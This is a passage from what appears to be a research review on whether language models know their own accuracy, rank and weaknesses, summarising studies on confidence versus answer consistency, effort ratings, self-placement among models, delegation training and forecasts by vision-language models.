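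Yax and colleagues traced the difference to how close the test was to the training data. The held-out arithmetic questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on one-digit additions and on harder multiplications. None of the other medical topics is that close to ophthalmology. Each model was also tested on all five datasets. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on academic and medical questions. In models trained on academic or medical questions, it tracked consistency on every dataset. The pattern also held for individual questions: the further a question was from the nearest training questions, as measured by a separate model that compares the meanings of texts, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49).

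Early in training, the models' confidence came to follow their consistency on both familiar and unfamiliar topics. They learned their actual accuracy on the academic and medical questions later, and only for the questions they trained on.

### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as a first-person form of self-monitoring, in which the model reads a property of its own internal state. That state is available for any question, which would explain why the skill transfers so easily to new questions. Accuracy tracking resembles third-person knowledge. The model has learned how it performs on certain questions, which an outsider could also learn from its marked answers, and this knowledge doesn't transfer well to other kinds of questions.

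On this view, a model may be unable to detect some of its own errors. It learns from text that contains falsehoods, and it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If both produce the same internal state, the model can't use that state to tell them apart. Yax and colleagues point to similar evidence from people, whose confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

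A model's final activations directly determine the probabilities of its answers, so a probe that finds consistency there might just be picking up the answer the model is about to give. To check, Yax and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On academic and medical questions, confidence followed consistency somewhat less closely than before (for Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.88), but still more closely than it followed accuracy, by about the same margin. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, that advantage shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Consistency information therefore exists well before the output, and accuracy tracking seems to need the later layers.

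This dissociation runs in only one direction. Reading the number halfway through the network leaves less computation to work it out, and tracking accuracy may simply be the harder of the two tasks.

The data also don't fully support the labels "first-person" and "third-person". Yax and colleagues did not train one model to predict another's accuracy or consistency, so their experiment does not show that the first-person signal is available only to the model itself. If different models give inconsistent answers to the same questions, one model could also predict much of another's consistency. The 2022 crossed-training experiment tested this kind of prediction and found a small advantage for a model's own forecasts on only one of the two models.

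The experiment used only multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without reasoning. A model that can reason at length might detect a firm mistake by checking its answer, which would give it information that neither signal contains. The ten models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Yax and colleagues give their size as 3 to 9 billion weights, although one, Microsoft's Phi-4, has 14 billion. The researchers also stored the weights at reduced precision to save memory.

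### Asking about effort and ability

Self-ratings other than confidence could also predict errors. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks, from coding to moral judgement, and rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales. The scales were confidence, effort, ability, understanding and three about feelings or motives, such as how pleasant the task was. The researchers reversed the effort scale, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

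Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best scale beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points of AUC for commercial models and 8.4 points for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures slightly overstate the advantage over confidence because they use whichever scale was best for each model. Prompting GPT-5.2 mini for several candidate answers also improved its confidence ratings enough to at least match its ability ratings, which had an AUC of 0.89. For the two open models in that comparison, effort remained a much better predictor than confidence. The ratings of feelings and motives predicted little on their own.

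Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings. A rating of effort is not a probability, so any measure of its calibration depends on how the ratings are converted into probabilities. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort ratings contained information that confidence lacked. Adding them to a statistical model that already used confidence improved its predictions of failure for every language model tested, especially the open ones.

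Answers to questions about effort were usually the best predictor of correctness on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while answers about confidence and ability were more often best on tasks that mainly require recalling a fact. This makes sense because recalling a wrong fact need not take more work than recalling a right one, whereas a long calculation gives more opportunity for signs of trouble to appear.

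A model could infer effort from the length of its own answer or from the look of the question, so these results do not establish that it has a separate faculty for sensing effort. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort ratings still predicted failure after they controlled for length, and largely did so after they controlled for an outside rating of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings depend on the model as well as the question. But ratings of effort, ability and understanding mostly rose and fell together across answers, separately from ratings of feelings and motives, so these three ratings may draw on largely the same information.

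The researchers also had the models use the scales before attempting hard tasks, which the models could decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it first considered its confidence, it was right on 35% of the questions it chose to answer, and when it considered its effort instead, on 39%. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy barely improved, even though its advance ratings were informative, because it seldom declined the questions it would get wrong.

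A model can therefore make a good forecast and still fail to act on it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap. In the contract experiment, however, Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all the models' decisions fitted the probabilities they stated. The prompt may explain this difference, because it asked for a probability and a decision in the same short reply and told the model to decline any contract it was unsure of. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* uses actions as its measure, ignoring what models say about themselves and testing whether they can use their confidence strategically.

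### One judgement from several sources

Even this one kind of self-knowledge seems to combine several things. A model's forecast can draw on how hard the question is in general, how consistent the model's own answers are, and what it has learned about its record on similar questions. Its overall confidence can also change independently of these, as it did when Sonnet became more cautious. A single process may still combine the sources into one number, since Yax and colleagues found both of their signals in the same probe's output. How a model weighs the sources for a given question is unknown.

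The mixture makes it harder to compare models. Suppose two models sense their own consistency equally well and base their confidence only on that. Each faces 100 questions, answers 80 consistently and 20 inconsistently, and gets 5 of those 20 right. Of the 80 consistent answers, the better-informed model gets 76 right and the other gets 48. If both state high confidence when consistent and low confidence when inconsistent, the better-informed model has an AUC of 0.86 and the other 0.61. The whole difference comes from what they know about the world. A study that correlates AUC with another kind of self-knowledge could therefore find a strong relation even where the models differ only in how much they know.

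## Placing oneself relative to other models

Overconfidence about one's own answers is a different mistake from overconfidence about one's rank. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy call the first overestimation, which means believing that one's performance is better than it is. They call the second overplacement, which means believing that one's performance is better, relative to others', than it is. If a model scores x and its rival scores y, and the model's estimates of those scores are x̂ and ŷ, then

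overestimation = x̂ − x

overplacement = (x̂ − ŷ) − (x − y).

A model can underestimate its own score and still overplace itself relative to a rival, or do the reverse. Suppose both get 9 out of 10 on an easy quiz, and the model guesses 8 for itself and 7 for the rival. It has underestimated itself by 1 and overplaced itself by 1. On a hard quiz, both get 2, and the model guesses 3 for itself and 4 for the rival, so it has overestimated and underplaced itself. Moore and Healy found this pattern in people and explained it by a lack of information. Someone who is unsure of a score guesses something closer to the average. People know less about other people's scores than about their own, so their guesses about others are closer to the average.

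A model can also place itself relative to others on a whole test or on a single question. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60, including 10 that A gets wrong. Someone who knows the overall ranking can get 80 right by sending every question to A, and 90 if they also know which 10 questions favour B. Shared difficulty does not help identify those 10, because it lowers both models' chances. Identifying them requires model-specific knowledge, which is information about one model's performance that shared difficulty and other models' results do not provide.

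### When most models can reasonably rank themselves above average

A common test of overplacement asks people whether they are better than the median and treats a majority of "yes" answers as proof of error. In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that this reasoning is mistaken. In a group of models where half are strong and half are weak, for example, each might start by giving itself a 50% chance of being strong. Each then takes an easy test that strong models always pass and weak ones pass 60% of the time, so 80% of the group pass. A model that passes should raise its estimate to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, so most of the group have good reason to think they are probably in the better half. A model that fails should lower its estimate to 0%. The average estimate is then 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 0% = 50%, which matches the share of strong models, so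 the group is calibrated.

This argument doesn't justify every case. If 70% of a group each claim at least an even chance of being in the top 30%, their beliefs can't be calibrated, because that would require at least 35% of the group to be in the top 30%. A researcher therefore needs the models' probabilities or actual results to find overplacement, not just a count of how many rank themselves first.

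### Three studies of overall placement

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted Moore and Healy's experiments for Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They showed each model ten multiple-choice science questions at a time, from high-school to doctoral level, and asked how many it could answer correctly. The model answered the questions in a separate prompt. To get estimates for "others", they had the same model repeat both steps while playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

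All three models gave higher estimates when playing experts and lower ones when playing laymen, but their accuracy hardly changed. The experiment therefore measures how a role affects a model's confidence. It involves no rival, because the "layman" is the same model with the same knowledge. The study's overplacement score has the opposite sign to Moore and Healy's, since it subtracts the model's error about itself from its error about the other person. The models overrate experts by more than they overrate themselves, which Xu and colleagues call overplacement and Moore and Healy would call underplacement.

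The study also shows that overestimation depends heavily on how a researcher asks. GPT-4o answered 36% of a sample of 100 short factual questions correctly. It estimated its score at 78% when it also answered the questions in the same prompt, but at 25% when it only estimated how many it could answer. A model's estimates for itself and for another model can therefore be compared only if both come from the same kind of prompt.

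A second study, *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), uses a guessing game to infer how models place themselves relative to other players. In the game, 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google picked a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average won. If the other players guess at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason well. Each model played 50 times against each of three types of opponent, which the prompt described as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you".

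Seven models did not clearly distinguish between the opponents or did so inconsistently. Among the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

Models' guesses against humans and against AIs differ widely, but this may simply reflect accurate expectations of how people play. People in such experiments typically guess between 22 and 33, so the winning number is usually between 15 and 22, and a guess of 20 makes sense. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. Only 8 of the 21 models had a lower median guess against AIs like themselves than against other AIs, and the average gap between the two medians was 1.15 points. Twelve models had a median guess of 0 against other AIs and could go no lower, although most of them guessed 0 more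 consistently against AIs like themselves. Even a clear gap would be ambiguous, because a model can expect similar opponents to be more predictable without expecting them to be more rational.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) checked models' verdicts against the correct answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then judged pairs of unlabelled answers, some including its own. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when they reversed the order of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 had the right answer in 66% of its pairs but chose its own answer in 73%. The stronger models chose their own answers more often than those answers were right, while the weaker ones often preferred another model's answer even when their own was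 right.

DeepSeek-V3's 73% combines many separate verdicts on pairs of answers, and the model was never asked where it ranked. A judge could reach 73% by choosing its own answer in 95% of the pairs it had won and 30% of those it had lost. It would not need any estimate of how it ranks overall to do this, because it may simply still judge its wrong answers to be correct.

Mahbub and Feng found signs that a judge's bias toward its own answers has two causes. When they replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, the judge recognised its own work less often and favoured its wrong answers less. Part of the bias therefore seems to come from a familiar style. But the bias grew when the judge first paraphrased the rival's answer so that both were in its own style, apparently because the judge could no longer go by style and chose the answer it agreed with.

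Moore and Healy's formula requires a model to predict both its own score and a named rival's on the same questions. None of these three studies collected that pair of predictions, so they provide little evidence about whether models know their overall rank.

### Why a weaker model can still be useful

Even a model that knows its rank may not know when its answer would be useful. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied this problem in forecasting, where a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model has often already produced a probability. They distinguish replacement advantage, which a model has if its forecasts are more accurate than the existing ones, from combination value, which it has if mixing its forecasts with the existing ones reduces the error. They measure error by the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the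 outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not).

For example, suppose a market gives two events a 60% chance each, and only the first happens. Its average loss is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. A model that gives the events 20% and 0% has a higher loss of (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32. But moving the market's forecasts 38% of the way towards the model's gives about 45% and 37%, for a loss of 0.22. The model's forecasts are worse overall, but they differ from the market's more on the second event, where the market is too high, than on the first, where the market is too low.

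The general rule uses two quantities for each event: d, the model's forecast minus the market's, and e, the market's forecast minus the outcome. The largest possible reduction in loss from moving along the line between the two forecasts is

(mean of d × e)² / (mean of d²).

In the example, this is (−0.10)²/0.26 = 0.038. A model adds nothing if its disagreements with the market, however strong, are unrelated to the market's errors.

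Tiwari and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 4,974 questions with known outcomes. The best model's loss was 24.94% higher than that of the existing forecasts after recalibration. Even so, combining the models with the existing forecasts, using a method learned from past results, reduced the loss by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The models moved the combined forecast more when markets were thinly traded or crowds were small.

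This benefit depends on the other forecaster's mistakes as well as the model's own, so a model's confidence in its own forecast is not enough to predict it. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues found that a record of how the forecasters had compared in the past was a better guide than the model's stated confidence. Showing a model the existing forecast cut the combination value roughly in half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, perhaps because the model moved towards that forecast and contributed less information of its own.

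### Twenty models and a shared scale of difficulty

The most direct test of whether models know their relative advantage on particular questions is *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. In this study, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question correctly. The models replied yes or no before attempting it. The questions came from six benchmarks:

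- SQuAD, a reading test that the researchers turned into a general knowledge test by removing the passages
- MMLU-Pro, an academic test, without its multiple-choice options
- LegalBench, with questions about clauses in contracts
- MATH, a set of competition problems
- Omni-MATH, with olympiad problems
- SciCode, a test of scientific programming

To find out whether the models shared one sense of difficulty, Moran and Whiting needed to compare their yes-or-no answers, but ordinary correlation can be misleading for this. Suppose model A answers yes to 90 of 100 questions and model B to 30, all of them among A's 90. The answers fit a single ordering of the questions by difficulty, with B switching from yes to no much earlier than A, yet their correlation is only 0.22.

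Tetrachoric correlation allows for different levels of caution. It assumes that each model has a hidden score for every question, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that the model answers yes when the score passes a threshold. Each model's share of yes answers determines its threshold. The estimated correlation between the two models' hidden scores is the one that would produce the number of questions to which both answered yes. For A and B, that correlation is 1.

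Repeating this for every pair of models gives a table of correlations. Factor analysis then finds the scale that accounts for the most variation in the hidden scores, then a second scale that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. To see how large a scale could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled each model's answers among the questions and reran the analysis.

The first scale accounted for 55% of the variation on the modified SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting conclude that on questions of knowledge, models largely share a sense of difficulty and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on the other benchmarks. On LegalBench, the second scale accounted for almost as much variation as the first (31% against 36%). On the mathematics and programming tests, the data did not fit the assumption of bell-shaped scores, so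 Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory. Even on SQuAD, the second scale accounted for 29%, much of which they attribute to models whose hidden scores are hard to estimate because they answered yes to almost everything or almost nothing.

### Pairwise calibration

Even with a large shared scale, the remaining differences between models may reflect model-specific knowledge. To test this, Moran and Whiting checked whether differences in confidence between two models matched differences in their results. They call this pairwise calibration, but in this report's terms it measures discrimination. The made-up example below shows how the test works.

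| Question | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's result | B's result | Forecast, A minus B | Result, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Wrong | Right | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Right | Wrong | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | No | No | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Choosing between the models by their forecasts gives the better model on questions 1 to 3 and the worse one on question 4. On questions 5 and 6, both models forecast their own performance perfectly, which would raise each model's AUC. But they could make these forecasts from difficulty alone, since question 5 is easy and question 6 is hard. The forecasts on these two questions don't help choose between the models.

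Kendall's τ (tau) turns the last two columns into a score. It takes every pair of questions and checks whether the question with the higher forecast difference also has the higher result difference. Of the 15 pairs here, 8 agree, 2 disagree and 5 are tied in at least one column. The version that corrects for ties is

τ = (8 − 2) / √(12 × 11) = 0.52,

where 12 is the number of pairs that differ in the forecast column and 11 the number that differ in the result column. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the forecasts contain no information about which model will do better.

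The real scores were far lower. The average τ over all pairs of models was 0.037 on the modified SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are slightly above chance. As a second comparison, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model but kept each forecast with its result. Each model then judged itself as well as before, but the models no longer found the same questions hard. On every benchmark except MATH, τ was much higher in the shuffled data. The forecasts therefore mostly captured difficulty that the models shared.

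Even the small positive scores need not reflect knowledge of particular questions. Suppose a strong and a weak model share one scale of difficulty, and each can roughly predict the hardest questions it can answer. Both will answer yes and succeed on easy questions, and answer no and fail on the hardest. In between, only the strong model will answer yes, and only it will succeed. Their τ will be positive because each can estimate its general level, even though neither has any special knowledge of individual questions. To remove this effect, the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy. The average τ then fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

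They also tested whether the shared sense of difficulty was accurate by calculating each question's position on the main scale of confidence and the main scale of performance. On the modified SQuAD, the two positions correlated at 0.591 across all questions. The correlation was 0.230 among contested questions, which between 10% and 90% of the models expected to answer and between 10% and 90% did answer correctly. Shared variation therefore fell from 35% to 5%. The correlation also fell on Omni-MATH, from 0.431 to 0.075, and on MMLU-Pro, from 0.376 to 0.189.

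Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which would lower almost any correlation. But the choice of model matters most on contested questions, and the models' shared sense of difficulty was a poor predictor there.

### The mathematics exception

On MATH, differences in confidence still predicted which model would do better even when the two models were equally accurate. The researchers traced this to pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. The median τ was 0.129 in these pairs, but it was not statistically significant in pairs where both models had such training or neither did.

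When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often started solving it and based their reply on how the attempt went. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. In this report's terms, the judgement was no longer prospective. The reply still helps someone choosing between models, but producing it takes some of the work the forecast was meant to save. The explanation also relies on an imperfect detector, which looks for signs such as mathematical notation and numbered steps. The researchers had no labelled examples with which to measure its accuracy.

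### Information that a yes or no leaves out

In a further experiment, the researchers asked one or two models per benchmark for the same forecast 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a finer measure of confidence. On the modified SQuAD, GPT-4o was fairly good at predicting which questions it would get right (AUC 0.731), but the average forecast of all the models predicted its results slightly better (0.751). The gap was larger for Claude 3 Haiku (0.622 against 0.750). Only on MMLU-Pro did a model predict its own results as well as the group average did.

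A group average can do better because it cancels out the errors of individual models, so this comparison does not prove that a model has no special information about itself. It does show that shared difficulty is enough for a good AUC. But shared difficulty does not indicate which of two equally accurate models will do better on a question, so if two models score well on the first task and near zero on the second, they may lack the necessary information rather than a separate faculty for comparison.

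The models' reasoning also contained information that their forecasts did not reflect. On LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash's forecasts were no better than guessing (AUC 0.474). A simple statistical model that counted features of the question and of Gemini's written reasoning, such as length and hedging words, reached an AUC of 0.788. Gemini tended to answer incorrectly after reasoning at greater length about whether it could answer.

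A yes-or-no answer is also a coarse measure. Two models that both answer yes count as equally confident, even if one would have given a probability of 95% and the other 55%. The study is therefore good evidence that models express little model-specific knowledge in such forecasts, but weaker evidence that they have none.

In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach and colleagues looked for this knowledge in the models' internal states. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal representation of the question or another model's. Overall, the two worked about equally well, because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions that only one of the models got right, the model's own representation worked better for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. A model may therefore hold some model-specific information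 about facts that is missing from its yes-or-no forecasts, though a classifier's success does not show that the model itself can use this information.

### Models trained to hand over questions

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can learn to judge their own abilities specifically. In the study, models read a question and decide, before answering it, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. Without training on this task, every model tested, including models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to answer more mathematics problems itself than it could solve.

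To create training data for six open-weight models, the researchers had each one attempt every question five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A decision earned +1 if it matched the model's record on the question and −1 if it did not.

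They scored the decisions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to a model's performance on solvable and unsolvable questions and has a maximum of 1. Since training might change what a model could solve, they measured its abilities again afterwards. On mathematics, the score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, rose from 0.51 to 0.80, while its ability to solve problems did not change. When they instead trained it simply to reproduce the correct decisions, its score fell to 0.41 and it kept only 13.3% of its original accuracy on the problems.

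The improvement carried over to 722 programming problems, although the models had trained only on mathematics or science. Yang and colleagues used these problems to test whether a model's decision to solve a problem reflected its own abilities or just the problem's general difficulty. They compared two Qwen models with OLMoE, a model from a different developer, and measured every model's success rate on each problem over 32 attempts. The table gives partial correlations between a Qwen model's decision to solve a problem and each model's success rate.

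| Model and training subject | With its own success rate, holding OLMoE's constant | With OLMoE's success rate, holding its own constant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.224 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.280 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.322 | 0.063 |

In every case, the decisions followed the model's own record more closely than OLMoE's. The researchers also tried a rule that delegated the same number of problems as the trained model, choosing those that OLMoE solved least often. The trained models beat this rule by 0.05 to 0.06 in macro F1, although they saw only the text of each problem, while the rule used OLMoE's results on 32 attempts.

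These comparisons are weaker evidence of model-specific knowledge than they appear, because OLMoE's success rate is an imperfect measure of shared difficulty. Suppose a model's decisions depend only on shared difficulty and correlate with it at 0.45. Suppose also that the model's own success rate correlates with shared difficulty at 0.9, and OLMoE's at 0.6. The two success rates then correlate at 0.54, and the partial correlation with the model's decisions is 0.32 for its own success rate and 0.07 for OLMoE's. These figures are almost identical to the real ones for Qwen3-4B trained on science, whose success rate correlated with OLMoE's at 0.528. A model with no special knowledge of itself could therefore have produced the same result.

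Yang and colleagues checked that the success rates were consistent between halves of the 32 attempts, but this only rules out random error. OLMoE's failures could be perfectly repeatable and still often be due to its own peculiarities. Averaging results across many models would measure shared difficulty better.

Another of their experiments pairs the decisions of a model trained for one size of Qwen with the problem-solving of another size. The share of questions chosen for solving differed from the share the model could solve by an average of 4.9 percentage points when the decisions came from the matching model, and by 7.2 points when they did not. But decisions from the smallest model fitted the overall accuracy of the two larger models better than those models' own decisions did. The researchers call this comparison only suggestive.

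### How much of the conflict training explains

Training could plausibly create model-specific knowledge. A model ordinarily gets little information about which questions it tends to get right, and Yang and colleagues' rewards supply that information. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, models learned their actual accuracy only on questions close to their training data, which suggests that such learning is possible but narrow. Kadavath and colleagues also found that training made models at most slightly better at predicting their own results than another model's.

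The two main studies don't isolate the effect of training, however, because they used different tests. Moran and Whiting found that differences in confidence between equally accurate models did not predict which would do better, except on MATH, where the reasoning models had often started solving the problems. Yang and colleagues did not run that test on their trained models. Their untrained models delegated at most 2 of the 722 programming problems, so they could hardly have shown any knowledge of their relative strengths on them. Training clearly made the models willing to delegate and better at choosing which questions to hand over. It is still uncertain whether they chose better because they had learned about themselves or because they had learned to recognise hard questions.

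Repeating Kadavath and colleagues' crossed-training experiment with these decisions could show whether the training teaches models about themselves or about the questions. The two models would need to be equally accurate but fail on different questions. If they learn about themselves, each should predict its own results better than the other model does after training on those same results. If both predict them equally well, the training has taught them about the questions.

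## Knowing one's weaknesses and limits

A model knows its weaknesses if it can tell, before seeing a particular problem, which kinds of task it tends to fail and under which conditions. "I am bad at geometry" and "I misread small text in blurry images" are claims of this sort. The models in Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, decided about one problem at a time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions each on charts, counting and geometry, and gets 90, 70 and 50 right. Beforehand, it forecast scores of 50, 70 and 90. Its average forecast equals its average accuracy of 70%, so a test that compared only the averages would not detect the errors. Now suppose the model can hand 100 questions to a stronger system that always answers correctly. It hands over the chart questions, because it forecast its lowest score there, and 220 of the 300 answers are right. Handing over 100 questions at random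 would have given about 240 right answers, and handing over the geometry questions would have given 260.

The same model could still have an AUC of 1 on geometry, however badly it forecast its total score, if it could tell after each problem whether its answer was wrong. A model may also know that it solves half of all geometry problems without being able to tell which ones.

Recognising that a question has no answer is a separate skill from knowing one's own weaknesses. Nobody can work out the area of a triangle knowing only that two of its sides are 3 and 4. A model that points this out has read the question carefully, but it has not shown that it knows how good it is at geometry.

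### Forecasts for visual tasks

Kim and Moon tested this kind of self-knowledge in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They gave 27 open and 6 proprietary models the same 12,855 questions, covering 13 kinds of visual task such as counting objects, reading text and solving mathematics problems from a figure. Before a model answered any questions, they gave it the name of one kind of task, a one-sentence definition and two examples with images, and asked what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. They averaged the forecasts over three wordings of the prompt and scored only the 11 kinds of task on which the benchmarks ranked the models reliably.

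Of the 26 open models that followed the answer format, 23 were too optimistic. On average, the open models forecast 84% accuracy and reached 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated their accuracy by 18 and 12 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra forecast 86% and reached 87%, but it was wrong about where its errors would lie. It expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where its 94% accuracy was among its best results.

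Kim and Moon compared seven kinds of task in pairs and checked whether each model had given the lower forecast to the kind it did worse on, giving more weight to pairs with large gaps. The open models' forecasts were right in 52% of cases, against 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the other models' average accuracy were right in 94%, and no open model's forecasts did as well. More accurate models were no better at predicting which kind they would do worse on. Among the proprietary models, only Claude Haiku 5.5's forecasts beat the predictions based on other models, by 85% to 70%.

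The gap means that most of the order is the same for every model and that the models failed to predict even this shared part. It does not mean that they overlooked information they had, because the 94% comes from test results, which a model does not have when it makes its forecast. The 52% also depends somewhat on the prompt, since the forecasts were right in 58–68% of cases with other example questions.

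When the prompt instead asked which of two kinds of task the model would do better on, the open models chose correctly only 42% of the time. They tended to name whichever kind came first, but each pair appeared in both orders, so this habit should pull the score towards 50%, not below it. A mistaken belief about reasoning and perception may partly explain the low score. On average, the models expected to do 7 points better on reasoning tasks, such as visual mathematics, than on perception tasks, such as reading text, but they did 10 points worse. They were slightly better informed about models in general. When they forecast the performance of "a typical vision-language model", they picked the kind of task that was harder for themselves in 59% of cases.

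The models also poorly predicted which conditions would make them fail. For counting, Kim and Moon raised the number of objects from 1–3 to as many as 50. Every open model predicted a smaller drop in accuracy than actually occurred, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for the most crowded images as for the emptiest. For blurred or partly covered images, most models predicted too large a drop, often to zero accuracy. Part of that error is unrelated to vision, because random guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes right.

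### Residuals and a model's own weaknesses

A model could rank kinds of task by difficulty perfectly just by knowing what is hard for models in general. In Kim and Moon's data, the kind of task accounts for 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, and each model's overall level accounts for another 36%. The remaining 20% comes from particular models doing better or worse on some kinds of task than those two factors predict. Very little of that 20% is random error, so individual models do have their own weaknesses to know about.

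To isolate them, the researchers plotted a model's accuracy on each kind of task against the average accuracy of the other models and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = α + β × others' accuracy + e.

The residual e is the distance from the line. It is positive where the model does better than shared difficulty predicts and negative where it does worse. They fitted a second line to the model's forecasts, with its own residual d:

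forecast = α′ + β′ × others' accuracy + d.

The score is the correlation between d and e over the 11 kinds, which is a partial correlation. A model earns no credit if it forecasts 80% for everything or only follows shared difficulty. The table shows three of the 11 kinds for GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model that the researchers chose as typical.

| Kind of task | Accuracy | Others' accuracy | Residual of accuracy | Forecast | Residual of forecast |
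|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small details | 76% | 66% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% | 72% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Visual mathematics | 52% | 57% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

The line predicts 68% accuracy for the model at finding small details. The model's actual accuracy was 76%, so the residual is +8 percentage points. Its forecasts were rightly relatively high for reading text and relatively low for visual mathematics, but they were also relatively low for finding small details, its greatest relative strength. Across all 11 kinds, the correlation was 0.33.

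The average over the 26 open models was only 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28. As a control, Kim and Moon replaced each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves, which gave −0.01. The interval for the difference of 0.13 just includes zero. With other example questions, the 0.12 average fell to between 0.02 and 0.05. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the intervals treat the models as independent even though 12 of the 27 open models are versions of Qwen.

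### Learning from marked answers

Kim and Moon next added to the prompt a record of up to 15 earlier questions of the same kind, with the model's answers and whether each was right. The average error of the forecasts fell from 22 to 12 percentage points. Simply repeating the share of right answers in the record would have reduced it to about 9. When the record included the answers but not whether they were right, the error fell only to 19 points, so the models could hardly tell from their answers alone how well they had done.

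The models also relied on whatever record they were given. When the prompt presented another model's record as their own, their forecasts moved 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records. A forecast based only on a record of marks shows no self-knowledge beyond what anyone could learn from the same record.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models to predict their own accuracy, training on 21 to 25 kinds of task at a time and testing on kinds left out of training. As a control, which Yang and colleagues' study lacked, they also trained each model on another model's accuracy. In the table, "excess" is the model's average predicted accuracy minus its actual accuracy, in percentage points, and "choices" is how often the model correctly chose which of two unfamiliar kinds of task it would do better on.

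| Model | Excess, untrained | Excess, trained on own results | Excess, trained on another's | Choices, untrained | Choices, trained on own results | Choices, trained on another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 | 50% | 68% | 52% |

Models trained on their own results learned how well they do overall, and this carried over to new kinds of task. Models trained on another model's results learned that model's overall level, so the improvement did not come only from a general drop in confidence. But none of the trained models could reliably tell which new kinds of task were hard for it. Where a model's strengths ran against the usual order of difficulty, models trained on their own results chose correctly in 39–63% of cases. The residual correlation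 for GLM-4.6V-Flash rose from about zero to 0.36 after training on its own results, but it also rose to 0.40 after training on the results of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which tends to be strong where GLM is weak.

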